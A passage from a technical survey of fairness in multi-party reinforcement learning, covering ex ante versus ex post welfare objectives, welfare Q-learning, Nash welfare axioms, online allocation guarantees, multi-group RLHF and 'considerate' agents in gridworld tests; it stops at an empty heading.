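Fleurbaey and colleagues, like Broome, let a fair draw change the value of a result even without such effects. This makes dominance much less restrictive but leaves the main difficulty: a planner who wants to rank options rationally and assess separate groups independently still has to choose between giving priority to the worst-off and respecting people's preferences about risk.

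### Minimizing the sum of personal variances

A possibly simpler approach is to guarantee everyone a fair expected share and then make each person's result as predictable as possible. Babaioff and Grofman (2026) tested this idea for goods that people can't split in *On Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness via Sum-of-Variances Minimization*. They considered all lotteries that give each of n people an expected value of at least 1/n of what that person thinks the whole set is worth, and chose those with the smallest sum of personal variances. A person's variance is the average squared difference between their possible results and their expected result.

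The counterexample needs only two people and two goods. The first person values good A at 4 and good B at 96, and the second values them at 38 and 62. Each person's values sum to 100, so each is entitled to an expected value of at least 50. A natural solution is to give each person one good and toss a coin to decide who gets which. Either the first person gets 96 and the second gets 38, or the first gets 4 and the second gets 62. Both have an expected value of 50, and their variances are 2,116 and 144, a total of 2,260.

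The lottery with the smallest total variance gives (96, 38) with probability 25/31 and (0, 100), where the second person gets both goods, with probability 6/31. The first person now expects about 77 and the second still expects 50. The variances are about 1,439 and 600, which total about 2,039. But the first person gets nothing almost one time in five. That outcome fails even a weak test of fairness, which requires that a person stop envying another's bundle once some single good is removed from it. If good B is removed, the first person still envies the second for good A.

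The total falls because variance depends on both how evenly the probabilities are split and how far apart the results are. The gap between the first person's results grows only from 92 to 96, while the split changes from 50–50 to about 81–19. Babaioff and Grofman found the same failure when they minimized the largest personal variance, the sum of standard deviations, or either of two measures of how much people's variances or standard deviations differ.

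The method does better when everyone values the goods identically. The sum of variances is then the average squared distance from an equal division, so the best lottery uses only the divisions closest to equal. Babaioff and Grofman prove that, in each of these divisions, anyone who envies another person's bundle would stop envying it if any one good were removed. In one example with three people, though, someone gets goods worth only 825, when a different division would give everyone at least 912.

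The guarantee that fails when people have different valuations covers every possible result, so it is stricter than Fleurbaey's rule. The expected minimum rises from 21 for the coin toss to about 31 for the lottery with the smallest variances, and the average square-root equivalent rises from about 44 to 56. Fleurbaey's planner would therefore choose that lottery, even though it sometimes leaves the first person with nothing. To rule that out, a designer has to limit what the agent may do to anyone in a single episode, because a good average over episodes doesn't prevent it.

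## Algorithms that learn policies for these objectives

Whether a designer averages before or after applying the welfare function also affects how hard it is to find a good policy. If the designer knows how the environment works, the welfare of expected returns can be maximized efficiently. Maximizing expected welfare is harder, because the agent must remember what each party has already received, and the number of situations it must distinguish grows quickly with the number of parties. Researchers have tried several methods for dealing with this, mostly in small simulated worlds.

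### Why ordinary value iteration fails

Value iteration is a standard method for computing a policy. It gives each state a value, which is the highest expected reward the agent can still collect from there:

V(s) = max over actions a of [R(s, a) + γ × E(V(s′))], where s′ is the next state.

The method works because rewards are summed. The rewards an agent has already collected add the same amount to every option, so it can ignore them and compare only future rewards.

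This fails when the welfare function is nonlinear. Suppose the robot has one dose to deliver on each of two days, and W is the minimum of Ann's and Ben's totals. On the second morning, the robot is in the same state whichever patient it served the day before, but the right choice depends on whom it served. Applying W to each day's rewards and summing doesn't help, because one patient gets nothing each day. The daily minimum is therefore always 0, even though serving each patient once gives a minimum of 1 over the two days.

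A robot that looks only at the current state can do no better than toss a coin each day, which gives an expected minimum of 0.5. The loss can be much larger with more people. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes an environment where one of n users, chosen at random, gets a reward of 1, and the agent then gives 1 to every user except one. An agent that remembers who was lucky can leave that user out, so everyone ends up with 1. An agent without memory leaves out the right user one time in n, and otherwise somebody gets 0. Its expected Nash welfare is therefore 1/n, compared with 1 for the agent with memory.

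### Welfare of expected returns

For the welfare of expected returns, the computer can work with frequencies instead of state values. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, define q_h(s, a) as the probability that the agent is in state s at step h and takes action a. Party i's expected return is then

E(Gᵢ) = sum over h, s and a of q_h(s, a) × Rᵢ(s, a),

which is linear in the frequencies. The frequencies also have to fit the environment, since the probability of being in a state must equal the probability of arriving there from the step before. Those conditions are linear too. Maximizing a concave welfare function under linear conditions is a convex problem, which standard software can solve. If W is the minimum, the computer looks for the largest number v such that every party's expected return is at least v.

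The frequencies determine the policy. In state s at step h, the agent takes action a with probability q_h(s, a) divided by the total frequency of that state at that step. The agent therefore often chooses at random, as in the coin toss between Ann and Ben. It has to keep to this policy, because recalculating from scratch after each draw would bring back the problem of the second toss.

An agent that is allowed to randomize does not need to remember accumulated rewards under this objective. Any policy with memory takes each action in each state with some frequency, and a policy without memory that randomizes according to those frequencies gives every party the same expected return. An extra party therefore adds one more expected return to calculate and no extra states. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) write in *It's a matter of timescale* that the state must include accumulated rewards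 under this objective as well as under expected welfare, but under this objective memory can help only an agent that is not allowed to randomize.

### Expected welfare

For expected welfare, the usual solution is to make the accumulated returns part of the state. Siddique and colleagues pair each state s with a vector R of what every party has received so far. The agent's reward for a step that adds r to this vector is the resulting change in welfare:

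W(R + r) − W(R).

The intermediate terms cancel over an episode, leaving the welfare of the final vector minus the welfare of the starting one. The objective is again a sum of rewards, so value iteration works. In the two-day example, the robot gets no reward for the first dose because the minimum stays at 0. It gets a reward of 1 for the second dose if it goes to the other patient and 0 if it goes to the same one.

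Tracking each party's total makes the set of states much larger. If each total can take 21 values, the number of states grows by a factor of up to 441 with two parties and up to about 17 trillion with ten.

Fan and colleagues prove that finding the policy with the highest Nash welfare is APX-hard in general. This means that there is some level of accuracy no efficient algorithm can guarantee, assuming P ≠ NP, as is widely believed. Their proof considers an agent that hands out indivisible items one at a time to users who value them differently. Finding the best policy for this agent is the same as finding the division of the items with the highest Nash welfare, which is APX-hard even though nothing in this environment is random.

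The welfare of expected returns is easier to maximize here because the agent can give each user a chance of receiving each item, which in effect makes the items divisible. The hardness result also allows the number of users to grow. With two or three parties and small whole-number rewards, the larger table is often still manageable.

### What CVaR adds

CVaR has a third form, which suits computation:

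CVaR_α(Z) = max over c of [c − (1/α) × E(max(c − Z, 0))].

The formula subtracts a penalty for outcomes below the threshold c. For the robot's main road, with returns of 12, 12, 12 and 0, the best threshold at α = 0.5 is 12. The average shortfall is 3, so CVaR is 12 − 2 × 3 = 6, as before.

Under the combine-first objective, Z is the welfare of one episode. For a fixed c, the CVaR formula depends only on the average of a function of everyone's final returns. An agent that already tracks those returns to maximize expected welfare can maximize this average too. The only extra step for CVaR is a search over c, which repeats the calculation for different values.

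Replacing the mean with CVaR changes the risk-first objective more. Each party has its own threshold, and a party's shortfall is not a sum of per-step rewards, so the agent has to track everyone's accumulated returns here too. It may also need to randomize, and the algorithm has to search over n thresholds instead of one. The risk-first order is much easier to compute than the other order when both use the mean, but it loses most of that advantage with CVaR.

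### Welfare Q-learning

The methods above assume that the designer knows the environment. Q-learning doesn't require this. The agent keeps a table with an estimate, Q(s, a), of the future reward from taking action a in state s, and it corrects the estimate after each step. Fan and colleagues adapt the method in two ways:

- Each entry in the table is a vector with one estimate per user. When the agent updates an entry, it looks at the next state and uses the vector there with the highest welfare.
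- When the agent acts, it adds the rewards each user has already received to the estimates of future rewards, and picks the action with the highest welfare for the total.

This keeps the accumulated returns out of the table, but the estimates can be wrong. Suppose two users have received (9, 0) so far and W is Nash welfare, computed as the product of their returns. Action A leads to a choice between adding (0, 3) and adding (2, 2), while action B adds (0, 2.5). The table stores (2, 2) for A, because (0, 3) has zero welfare if we ignore past returns. The agent therefore compares 11 × 2 = 22 for A with 9 × 2.5 = 22.5 for B, and takes B. If it had taken A, it could have added (0, 3) and reached 9 × 3 = 27. Fan and colleagues accept that the table is not guaranteed to be optimal.

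They argue that the table always converges because each update brings any two tables closer together. That step appears to fail when two actions are nearly tied. For example, the next state's actions might be worth (2.01, 1) and (1, 2) in one table, and (2, 1) and (1, 2.01) in another. The tables differ by at most 0.01, but maximizing Nash welfare means choosing the first action in one table and the second action in the other, so the vectors passed back differ by about 1. The method may still converge in practice, but the proof doesn't seem to establish that it must.

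Fan and colleagues tested the method in two small grid worlds, averaging over 50 runs. In one, a taxi carries passengers on several routes, one passenger at a time, and each route counts as a user. In the other, an agent collects gold, gems and swords. Their method achieved the highest Nash welfare in both. An agent that maximized a weighted sum had the lowest Nash welfare in the taxi world, because no choice of weights made it serve every route. An agent that switched between single-route policies at a fixed interval came close to their method's Nash welfare there, but only after a search found the best interval, 227 steps, and the same approach did poorly in the second world.

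Nash welfare also has the advantage that changing the units of one party's reward doesn't change the best policy. When Fan and colleagues raised the reward for swords to 50 in their tests, the weighted-sum agent switched to collecting swords and ignored gems, while the Nash agent collected roughly the same mix as before.

These episodes last 10,000 steps, so the taxi has time to serve each route repeatedly. The results are good evidence that memory helps an agent take turns. They are less informative about harms that happen once, where the choice between expected welfare and the welfare of expected returns matters most.

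### The dispute between expected welfare and welfare of expected returns

Fan and colleagues defend expected welfare with an example much like Lottery. One policy gives two users (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another gives each of them 0.5 − ε for certain, for a small positive ε. Nash welfare, computed as the geometric mean of the expected returns, is 0.5 for the first policy and 0.5 − ε for the second, so an agent that maximizes it picks the first. But every episode of that policy leaves one user with nothing. They want to avoid calling a policy fair if it is fair only on average across episodes.

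The example is persuasive because ε is small, but expected Nash welfare is higher under the certain policy for any ε that leaves each user with something. Maximising it would mean choosing a certain 0.01 for each user over the draw, giving up 98 per cent of the total. Both users would prefer the draw, so this is an extreme case of the ex ante Pareto violation that Fleurbaey's rule allows.

Siddique and colleagues disagree. They write that expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness because the welfare function is nonlinear, so a designer must use the welfare of expected returns instead. But nonlinearity only explains why the two objectives differ, not which one is fairer. Someone who cares about final results could use the same fact to argue for expected welfare.

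The method of Siddique and colleagues also doesn't match their argument. They use changes in welfare as training rewards, in an enlarged state space. These rewards add up to expected welfare, but they treat the sum as equivalent to the welfare of expected returns. The two can rank policies differently. For example, suppose a generalized Gini function gives a weight of 0.75 to the worse-off user and 0.25 to the better-off user. An even draw between (1, 0) and (0, 1) has an expected welfare of 0.25, while the welfare of its expected returns is 0.5. A certain 0.4 for each user scores 0.4 on both measures. The training rewards therefore favor the certain 0.4, while the stated objective favors the draw. Their reported results apply the welfare function to the average returns of 100 runs, so they measure the welfare of expected returns even though they trained for expected welfare. Expected welfare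 is never higher than the welfare of expected returns, so raising it at least raises a lower bound on what they measure.

Fan and colleagues' algorithm has the opposite problem. Its table stores average future returns, and the agent applies the welfare function to those averages. If the environment rather than the agent tosses the coin, the table values the draw at (0.5, 0.5). The agent then prefers the draw to 0.5 − ε each, which is the choice Fan and colleagues wanted to avoid.

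Distributional reinforcement learning can correct this by having the agent learn the whole distribution of future returns instead of the average. For the draw, the agent would store the outcomes (1, 0) and (0, 1), each with probability 1/2, apply Nash welfare to each and get an average of 0. It still has to account for the past, because the best later actions depend on what each party has already received. It also has to learn a joint distribution over all the parties' returns, because separate distributions for each party can't distinguish Lottery from Shared fate.

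### Correcting an agent after training

Siddique and colleagues designed their method for an agent that has already learned to maximize a total. They leave its policy π unchanged and train a separate program, QFair, to estimate how each action will affect welfare, given the state and the returns so far. The corrected agent then takes action a with a probability proportional to

π(a | s) × exp(λ × QFair score of a),

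where λ sets the strength of the correction. At λ = 0, the agent behaves as before. No value of λ can make it take an action that the original policy never takes.

They tested this in three small simulations. The entries in the return vectors represent two animal species in one simulation, three kinds of resource in another and four crops in the third, so none of them represent people. The table shows results for PPO, a common learning algorithm, in the resource and crop simulations, which have more than two entries.

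| Agent | Crops: total | Crops: lowest return | Resources: total | Resources: lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original PPO | 700 | 0.01 | 290 | 0.03 |
| PPO corrected by QFair | 804 | 0.03 | 296 | 0.22 |
| PPO trained on the Gini function | 483 | 52.12 | 280 | 57.05 |

The correction raised the total in both simulations and made returns less unequal, but it barely helped the worst-off entry, probably because the original agent rarely went near the neglected crop and so left little to reweight. Training on the Gini function from the start helped the worst-off far more, but it greatly reduced total crops and slightly reduced total resources. With a different learning algorithm, A2C, training on the Gini function left the lowest crop return at 0.00.

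The correction worked better in the simulation of sea otters and the abalone they eat, where the corrected agents kept the smaller population higher than the original agents or those trained on the Gini function did.

### Harms that build up over time

Mertens and colleagues argue that a designer may need more than one of these objectives at once. In their example, a company assigns three workers to three tasks that expose them to a toxic substance, and each worker's dose is a separate entry in the return vector. A high dose on one day can cause immediate harm, which calls for applying the welfare function at every step. Moderate doses can add up to harm over a month, which calls for expected welfare over monthly episodes. Low doses can cause harm over years, which calls for the welfare of expected returns.

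Limiting daily harm can conflict with limiting monthly harm. Apart from random variation, the most dangerous task gives the three workers daily doses of 17.5, 28 and 56, because they differ in skill. Harm rises steeply at around 25 for a single day and around 400 for a 30-day month. Only the most skilled worker can do the task without exceeding 25 on a typical day, but doing it every day brings that worker's monthly dose to 525. An agent that judges each day separately will tend to leave the same person on the task, while one that judges the whole month has a reason to rotate the workers, even though this exposes someone else to a more dangerous daily dose.

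Mertens and colleagues conclude that the field needs methods that optimize for all these timescales together. An agent could already account for both daily and monthly harm by tracking each worker's accumulated dose and adding the two penalties. Including harm over years is harder because the agent would have to combine an average over episodes with a judgment about each one.

### Axioms and the cost of learning

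Mandal and Gan approach the choice of welfare function through axioms. They require that a fair objective

- rises whenever a policy gives someone a higher expected return and nobody a lower one,
- treats all parties alike,
- changes continuously as the frequencies of two policies are blended, and
- ranks two policies only by the ratios between each party's expected returns under them.

They prove that if every state has at least four actions, only Nash welfare and its increasing transformations satisfy all four conditions. The minimum fails the first and last, and the generalized Gini function fails the last.

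The argument for Nash welfare depends mostly on the condition on ratios, which is open to doubt. It makes halving one party's return exactly as bad as doubling another's is good, however well off they are. Nash welfare therefore ranks (100, 1) and (50, 2) equally. This is useful if nobody knows how to compare the parties' units. But if the numbers measure comparable harms, a designer may reasonably care more about the party with a return of 1 than the rule allows. The axioms also start from expected returns, so they don't help a designer choose between ex ante and ex post objectives.

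Mandal and Gan prove a guarantee for those who find Nash welfare too lenient. Maximizing Nash welfare gives each of the n parties at least 1/n of the expected return that party would get under the policy that maximizes the lowest expected return. With ten parties, the guarantee is only a tenth, and in some environments a party's share comes arbitrarily close to that limit.

They also study an agent that has to learn how the environment works. After each episode, the agent considers all the models of the environment that fit its experience, and follows the best policy for the most favorable one. Its regret is the total shortfall, over T episodes, from the score of the best policy. For S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, with rewards between 0 and 1, regret grows no faster than the following, apart from logarithmic factors:

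- minimum and generalized Gini: H² × S × √(AT)
- Nash welfare, as a product: n × Hⁿ⁺¹ × S × √(AT)

The second limit grows exponentially with the number of parties, and Mandal and Gan prove that some exponential growth is unavoidable. Much of this growth comes from the scale of the product, which can reach Hⁿ because each return can be as high as H. Divided by that maximum, the limit for Nash welfare is n × H × S × √(AT). This is n times the limit for the minimum, H × S × √(AT), so it grows linearly with the number of parties.

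Learning with the Gini function takes no more data than with the minimum, but planning is slow because Mandal and Gan's version has a separate condition for every possible order of the parties from worst-off to best-off. With ten parties, there are about 3.6 million conditions.

If the same people take part in every episode, the agent can aim to raise the lowest total return any of them receives over all T episodes, instead of the lowest expected return in each episode. Mandal and Gan treat this as a game in which one program chooses policies to maximize a weighted sum of rewards, while an opponent shifts the weights towards whoever is doing badly. This lowers the upper bound on regret by a factor of H. Because the weights stay fixed during each episode, the agent can also use ordinary single-reward methods.

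### Portfolios of policies

A designer who doesn't want to commit to one welfare function can prepare a few policies for people to choose between. Kim and colleagues do this for the power means. They look for a small set of policies such that, for every p from minus infinity to 1, some policy in the set achieves at least a chosen fraction of the best possible score. Their method starts with a low p, finds the best policy, and raises p until that policy's score falls below the chosen fraction. It then finds a new policy and repeats the process.

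The number of policies needed depends on the chosen fraction and on the ratio between the highest and lowest possible rewards. In Kim and colleagues' tests, ten or fewer were enough:

| Test | One policy | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid to 12 groups of neighborhoods | 0.706 | 1.000 with 5 policies |
| Calls to mothers in a health program in India | 0.924 | 1.000 with 7 policies |
| Taxi with 4 routes | 0.66 | 0.99 with 10 policies |

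Each figure is the lowest fraction of the best score reached across the tested values of p. The best score comes from a fixed collection of policies trained in advance, so a better policy may exist even when the figure is 1.000. The taxi results also varied with the randomness of training, and a set of eight policies reached only 0.87. Finding a good set can take a lot of computation. The ten taxi policies required 144 rounds of optimization, while a method that used ten rounds reached 0.92.

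Kim and colleagues used expected welfare for the taxi test and the welfare of expected returns for the other two. Their method works with either objective, but each portfolio covers only one. A single portfolio can serve people who disagree about how much priority the worst-off should get, but those who disagree about whether fairness applies to chances or results would need two.

### Allocating before everyone has arrived

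In many problems, the agent has to help some people before it knows what others will need. Dütting, Feldman and Molina (2026), in *Fair Prophets*, study this for an agent that divides a fixed budget among n people who arrive one at a time. When person i arrives, the agent learns how much that person would benefit from each unit and decides at once how much to give. Dütting and colleagues compare the agent with a "prophet" who knows everyone's benefit in advance, and ask what fraction of the prophet's welfare the agent can always achieve if it knows the probabilities. In terms of the power means, the answers are:

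| Welfare function | Welfare of expected returns | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|
| p between 0 and 1 | 1/2 | at least 0.193 |
| p = 0 (Nash welfare) | 1/2 | 1 |
| p below 0 | 1/2 | 1/n |

The ex ante guarantee stays at one half however much the welfare function favors the worst-off, but the ex post guarantee drops sharply when p is below 0. Suppose W is the minimum and there are two patients. The first gains 1 from a full bottle of medicine, and the second may gain 1 or only 0.01. The prophet splits the bottle evenly if the second patient would gain 1, but saves almost all of it for that patient if the gain would be 0.01. The agent has to treat the first patient without knowing which case it is in. An even split always achieves at least 1/n of the prophet's score, and no strategy can guarantee more.

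Nash welfare is an exception because the product of the patients' benefits equals the product of their shares times the product of their gains per unit. An even split maximizes the product of the shares whatever the gains are, so the agent can choose the best split without knowing them.

The guarantees are weaker if the agent has only samples from past cases. For the welfare of expected returns with p below 0, no finite number of samples raises the guarantee above 1/n, because the agent can't reliably identify the one person who needs most of the budget. For expected welfare with p between 0 and 1, one sample per person guarantees a fraction of 1 / (4 × 3^((1 − p)/p)), which is 1/12 at p = 0.5 but less than 1/78,000 at p = 0.1.

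These guarantees are for the worst case, measured against someone who can see the future. Low guarantees suggest that when decisions are immediate and irreversible, it may be impossible to do well at giving strong priority to the worst-off in every episode. An agent with a low guarantee could still usually do well, and other realistic agents might do no better.

### Training language models for several groups

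Some methods for training language models from human feedback use similar objectives. In the usual method, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to give answers with high predicted rewards. If groups of people want different things, a single reward model tends to reflect the majority's preferences. Kim and colleagues cite work that combines several reward models using Nash welfare, the minimum, or a family of functions equivalent to the power means. Their example for the minimum is *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024).

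Suppose 90 per cent of users want short answers and 10 per cent want long ones, and an answer scores 1 for a user who gets the preferred length and 0 otherwise. A model that maximizes the average over all users always gives short answers, so the overall average is 0.9 and the minority's average is 0. If the objective is instead the lowest group average, the best mixture gives short answers half the time, and each group averages 0.5. This raises the minority's average from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the average over all users from 0.9 to 0.5.

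The choice of policy also depends on whether the objective averages scores before or after taking the minimum across groups. Suppose medium-length answers score 0.45 for everyone. Maximizing the lowest group average still favors the mixture, although every answer in it scores 0 for one of the groups. An objective that takes the minimum for each answer and then averages would choose the medium length. The mixture is easier to defend for people who ask many everyday questions than for someone with a single question about a serious illness.

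## Experiments with agents that count other people's future returns

The algorithms above count what each party receives during an episode. But an agent can also affect people after it has finished, for example by leaving with a key that the next person needs. *Be Considerate*, by Alamdari, Klassen, Toro Icarte and McIlraith, handles this by adding a term to the agent's reward for how well others can still do from the state it leaves behind. The preprint came out in 2021 and a revised version in 2022, with tests in gridworlds (small simulated worlds made of squares).

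### The formula and its four versions

The acting agent goes first. Once it reaches a final state s′, other agents act, each following a fixed policy. A value function V gives the expected return that someone can still get from each state. The acting agent may not know what the others want, so it works with a set of possible value functions and a probability P(V) for each. Its reward is

- α₁ × r at every step before the last, and
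- α₁ × r + γ × α₂ × F(s′) at the last step,

where r is its own reward and F(s′) summarizes what the final state is worth to others. The weights α₁ and α₂ are called caring coefficients. If α₂ is 0, the agent ignores everyone else, and if α₁ is 0, it ignores its own reward.

The preprint gives four main versions of the added term:

- Expected value: the average of V(s′) over the possible value functions.
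- Worst case: the lowest V(s′) among all value functions with a probability above zero.
- No worsening: the average of min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the initial state. The agent loses reward for making things worse but gains nothing for making them better.
- Worst-off party: the lowest value of αᵢ × (party i's average V(s′)), where each party has a separate weight αᵢ and a separate set of possible value functions.

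A made-up example shows how they differ. A robot has finished cooking in a kitchen that Ann and Ben share. It can leave the kitchen unchanged, leave them a spicy dish that Ann is equally likely to love or hate, or rearrange the shelves to suit Ann. The robot's own reward is the same in every case. All weights are 1, and Ann and Ben each get half the total probability in the first three versions.

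| Final state | Ann's possible values | Ben's value | Expected value | Worst case | No worsening | Worst-off party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 or 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Spicy dish | 10 or 0 | 4 | 4.5 | 0 | 2.25 | 4 |
| Shelves moved | 9 or 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 |

The expected-value version moves the shelves, because Ann's gain outweighs Ben's loss. The worst-off version is averse to inequality, so it doesn't move the shelves, but it accepts the dish because it averages over Ann's possible tastes before comparing her with Ben. The worst-case version is averse to uncertainty about whose values apply, so it rejects the dish. The no-worsening version also makes no change to the kitchen. Of these last two, only the worst-case version rewards a change that helps everybody.

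None of the four is averse to bad luck after the agent has left, because V already averages over that luck. If the robot leaves a pan where Ann has a 1 per cent chance of losing 100 points, her value falls by 1, just as it would with a certain loss of 1. The preprint suggests that the worst-case version may help to avoid rare disasters, but this applies to outcomes that are bad under an unlikely value function, not to unlikely accidents.

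The worst-off version is ex ante about some risks and ex post about others. It averages over chance events after the final state, then takes the minimum across parties. Training averages that minimum over the final states the agent might reach. A coin toss for Ann and Ben's single dose gives them the same chances whether it takes place before or after the robot leaves, but the timing changes the average minimum. If the toss takes place after the robot leaves, each has a value of 0.5, so the minimum is 0.5. If it takes place before, one of them always has a value of 0, so the average minimum is 0.

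The weights in the worst-off version also have to be chosen carefully. If returns are negative, as in the key and garden tests below, a larger αᵢ makes party i look worse off and so protects them more. But if returns are positive, it makes party i look better off and can remove their protection altogether.

### Two agents and one key

The main test world resembles the video game Minecraft. Each agent has to collect wood, a hammer and a key, then enter a factory, make a box and leave. There is only one key, and agents can store it in only two places.

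In one experiment, the preprint lets both agents act at once. Instead of a term at the end, the acting agent receives a weighted share of the other agent's reward at every step. The other agent follows a fixed rule, and if the key is missing once it has its materials, it waits at one of the storage places. With α₁ = 1, the acting agent learned three different policies as α₂ rose:

| Weight α₂ | Acting agent's return | Other agent's return | Total |
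|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Below 1/90, the agent leaves with the key, and the other agent loses 100 points for failing to make a box. Between 1/90 and 1, the agent loses one more point by putting the key back before it leaves. Above 1, it lets the other agent use the key first.

The thresholds follow from the returns, since the agent maximizes its own return plus α₂ times the other's. Leaving with the key and putting it back are equally good when

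−24 − 123α₂ = −25 − 33α₂, so 90α₂ = 1 and α₂ = 1/90.

Putting the key back and waiting are equally good when

−25 − 33α₂ = −33 − 25α₂, so 8α₂ = 8 and α₂ = 1.

The lower threshold is very small because one point of effort saves the other agent 90 points. If the penalty for failing to make a box were 20 points instead of 100, the threshold would be 1/10. At the upper threshold, the agents swap places and the total stays the same, so a higher weight only changes which agent has to wait.

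In another experiment, the agents act one after the other, and the acting agent can also carry extra materials to the factory for the next one. The researchers trained the acting agent 700 times, raising α₂ from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.01. At low positive weights it returned the key, losing few or no points. At high weights it carried extra wood, which lost it 12 points, and the average return of the two agents fell. This follows from the formula, because at α₂ = 1 the agent maximizes the sum of the two returns, so no other weight can produce a higher sum. The 2022 version of *Be Considerate* instead presents the result as a warning against too much caring.

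### Kitchens and other people's abilities

The 2022 version adds four tests in a shared kitchen. They compare the expected-value version with an agent that has no added term and with one based on earlier work by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues. The Krakovna-style agent also values the final state by what someone could do from there, but it assumes that they have the same abilities as itself. In the table, each pair gives the extra steps for the acting agent and then for the next one, and "fails" means the next agent can't complete its task.

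| Test | No added term | Acting agent's abilities | Next agent's abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, fails | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, fails | 1, fails | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, fails | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the salad test, both considerate agents close the fridge so that the food doesn't spoil. In the cookie test, both turn on the oven, which saves the next cook two steps. The two agents act differently only when the next cook differs from the agent. In the peanut test, the next cook has an allergy, so the agent has to disinfect the kitchen rather than just wipe it down. In the salt test, a tall agent that assumes the next cook is equally tall puts the salt on the top shelf.

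These results support recording outcomes person by person. However, the acting agent in the kitchen tests knows the next agent's value function for certain. The tests therefore show that the method uses correct information well, but they do not show that a designer could obtain that information.

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) extends the method to people who can't see everything the robot has changed. It makes a person's value depend on what that person has observed as well as on the final state. In one test, the robot needs items from two cupboards and can leave them in either one afterwards. A robot that assumes the person sees everything puts all the items in the cupboard that is quickest for the person to reach. A robot with the extended method loses 4 points by putting each item back where the person expects it. In another test, it loses 2 points by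 walking around a "Wet Floor" sign that it would otherwise knock over, so that the person doesn't fall and lose 10. The researchers wrote the person's possible policies by hand. The robot counts a false belief as harmful only if it lowers the person's return.

### A garden, a fence and a doll

*Be Considerate* also lets the designer give each party a separate weight in the expected-value version. In one case, three agents have to walk to the same exit and lose a point for every step. Agent 2 has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points if somebody walks through it. Agent 1, the acting agent, gives itself and agent 3 a weight of 1. If it gives agent 2 a weight of 0, it walks through the garden. If that weight is 1, agent 1 goes around. If it is 10, agent 1 also puts up a fence, which loses it 50 points and forces agent 3 to take the longer path too.

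If agent 3 has to take d extra steps, building the fence takes away 50 + d points and saves agent 2 from losing 20. The fence is worth building once agent 2's weight is above (50 + d)/20, or a little over 2.5. Building it lowers the unweighted sum of returns by 30 + d. Agent 3 loses d points even though the acting agent cares about agent 3 as much as about itself. A large fixed weight favors one named party even when others are worse off. A generalized Gini function would instead give the largest weight to whoever is worst off in the final state.

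In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) offer that function as an option, along with voting within groups. Pluralistic alignment means making AI systems fit the values of many different people. They argue that an agent can do this without conforming to everyone's preferences, by pursuing its goals in ways that contribute to the group's welfare. They restate the earlier formulas and retell the garden case with Alice and Bob as agents 2 and 3, but report no new experiments.

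In the doll case, six agents enter a room from different places. Each wants to play with a doll, leave it for the next agent and go out the way it came in. With α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 10, three versions lead the acting agent to three different placements:

- The expected-value version puts the doll close to most of the agents.
- The worst-case version minimizes the distance to the agent farthest away.
- The no-worsening version leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would harm agent 6.

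Each possible value function here belongs to a different agent, so the worst-case version favors the worst-off agent. If the functions instead described what one person might want, the same formula would express aversion to uncertainty. The no-worsening version protects agent 6 from having the doll moved away because the doll happened to start next to it. If the doll had started next to another agent, this version would have protected that agent instead.

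A related version counts how many agents can still carry out a task. Five agents may later need a key, and the acting agent can leave it in a room that two of them can enter, a room that four can enter, or a more distant area open to all. It chooses the first room at a weight of 1, the second at 5, and the open area at 25. At a weight of 5, giving the fifth agent access adds only 5 × 1/5 = 1 point, too little to justify the longer walk.

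### Limitations

The method assumes that other agents follow fixed policies and, in its main form, that they wait until the acting agent has finished. *Be Considerate* acknowledges that the world seldom works this way, though a household robot that cleans while the residents are out comes close. People may also adapt to the agent. If they learn that a robot will always wait for the key, they may keep it longer, and a policy trained on the assumption that their behavior is fixed doesn't anticipate that.

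The added term can also give the agent a reason never to finish. If others' future returns are negative, finishing brings a penalty that the agent can postpone indefinitely. The researchers prove that an optimal agent will finish if there is no discounting, every step carries a penalty and some policy always reaches a final state, because the penalties for going on forever would then add up to infinity. The proof also requires α₁ to be above zero. A completely selfless agent isn't penalized for waiting, so if everyone else's future returns are negative, it does best by never finishing.

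Different agents' rewards may have incomparable scales, and the caring coefficients can correct for this only if the designer knows how to set them. The largest gap is that the researchers offer no method for obtaining the value functions. They mention observation, simulation and crowdsourcing as possible sources in the preprint, and they warn in the 2022 version that inaccurate value functions could lead the agent to harm people. Klassen and colleagues suggest inverse reinforcement learning, a way to infer people's rewards from their behavior. They note that the agent needs only the average of the possible value functions, but the worst-case version still needs the whole set.

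### Empathic Q-learning

An earlier method avoids the need for other people's value functions by using the agent's own. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, train an agent to imagine swapping places with another agent, and to value the other's position by the rewards it would expect there itself. For each action, the agent learns to estimate

β × (own value) + (1 − β) × (own value after swapping places),

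where β measures selfishness. At β = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning.

The experiments used two gridworlds. In one, a robot earns a point for every step it survives in a room with a wandering cat, and either can injure the other in a collision. More selfish robots hurt the cat more often and survived longer, because injuring the cat removed the only danger in the room. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming it. In the other world, a robot and a human collect batteries, with the first worth 1 point, the second 0.9, and so on. They divided the batteries most equally at β = 0.5. At β = 0.25, the robot took fewer than the human.

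The method works here because the cat and the robot both suffer in collisions, and the human and the robot value batteries similarly. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may earn a reward for plugging itself into a wall, which would not benefit a cat. It is more dangerous for the agent to overlook a harm that it does not experience itself. An agent without allergies has no bad experience of peanuts to project onto anyone else, so it would fail the peanut test for the same reason as the Krakovna-style agent. The method also handles only one other agent at a time, and in the experiments the robot knows where that agent is even when it is out of sight.

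### Later tests

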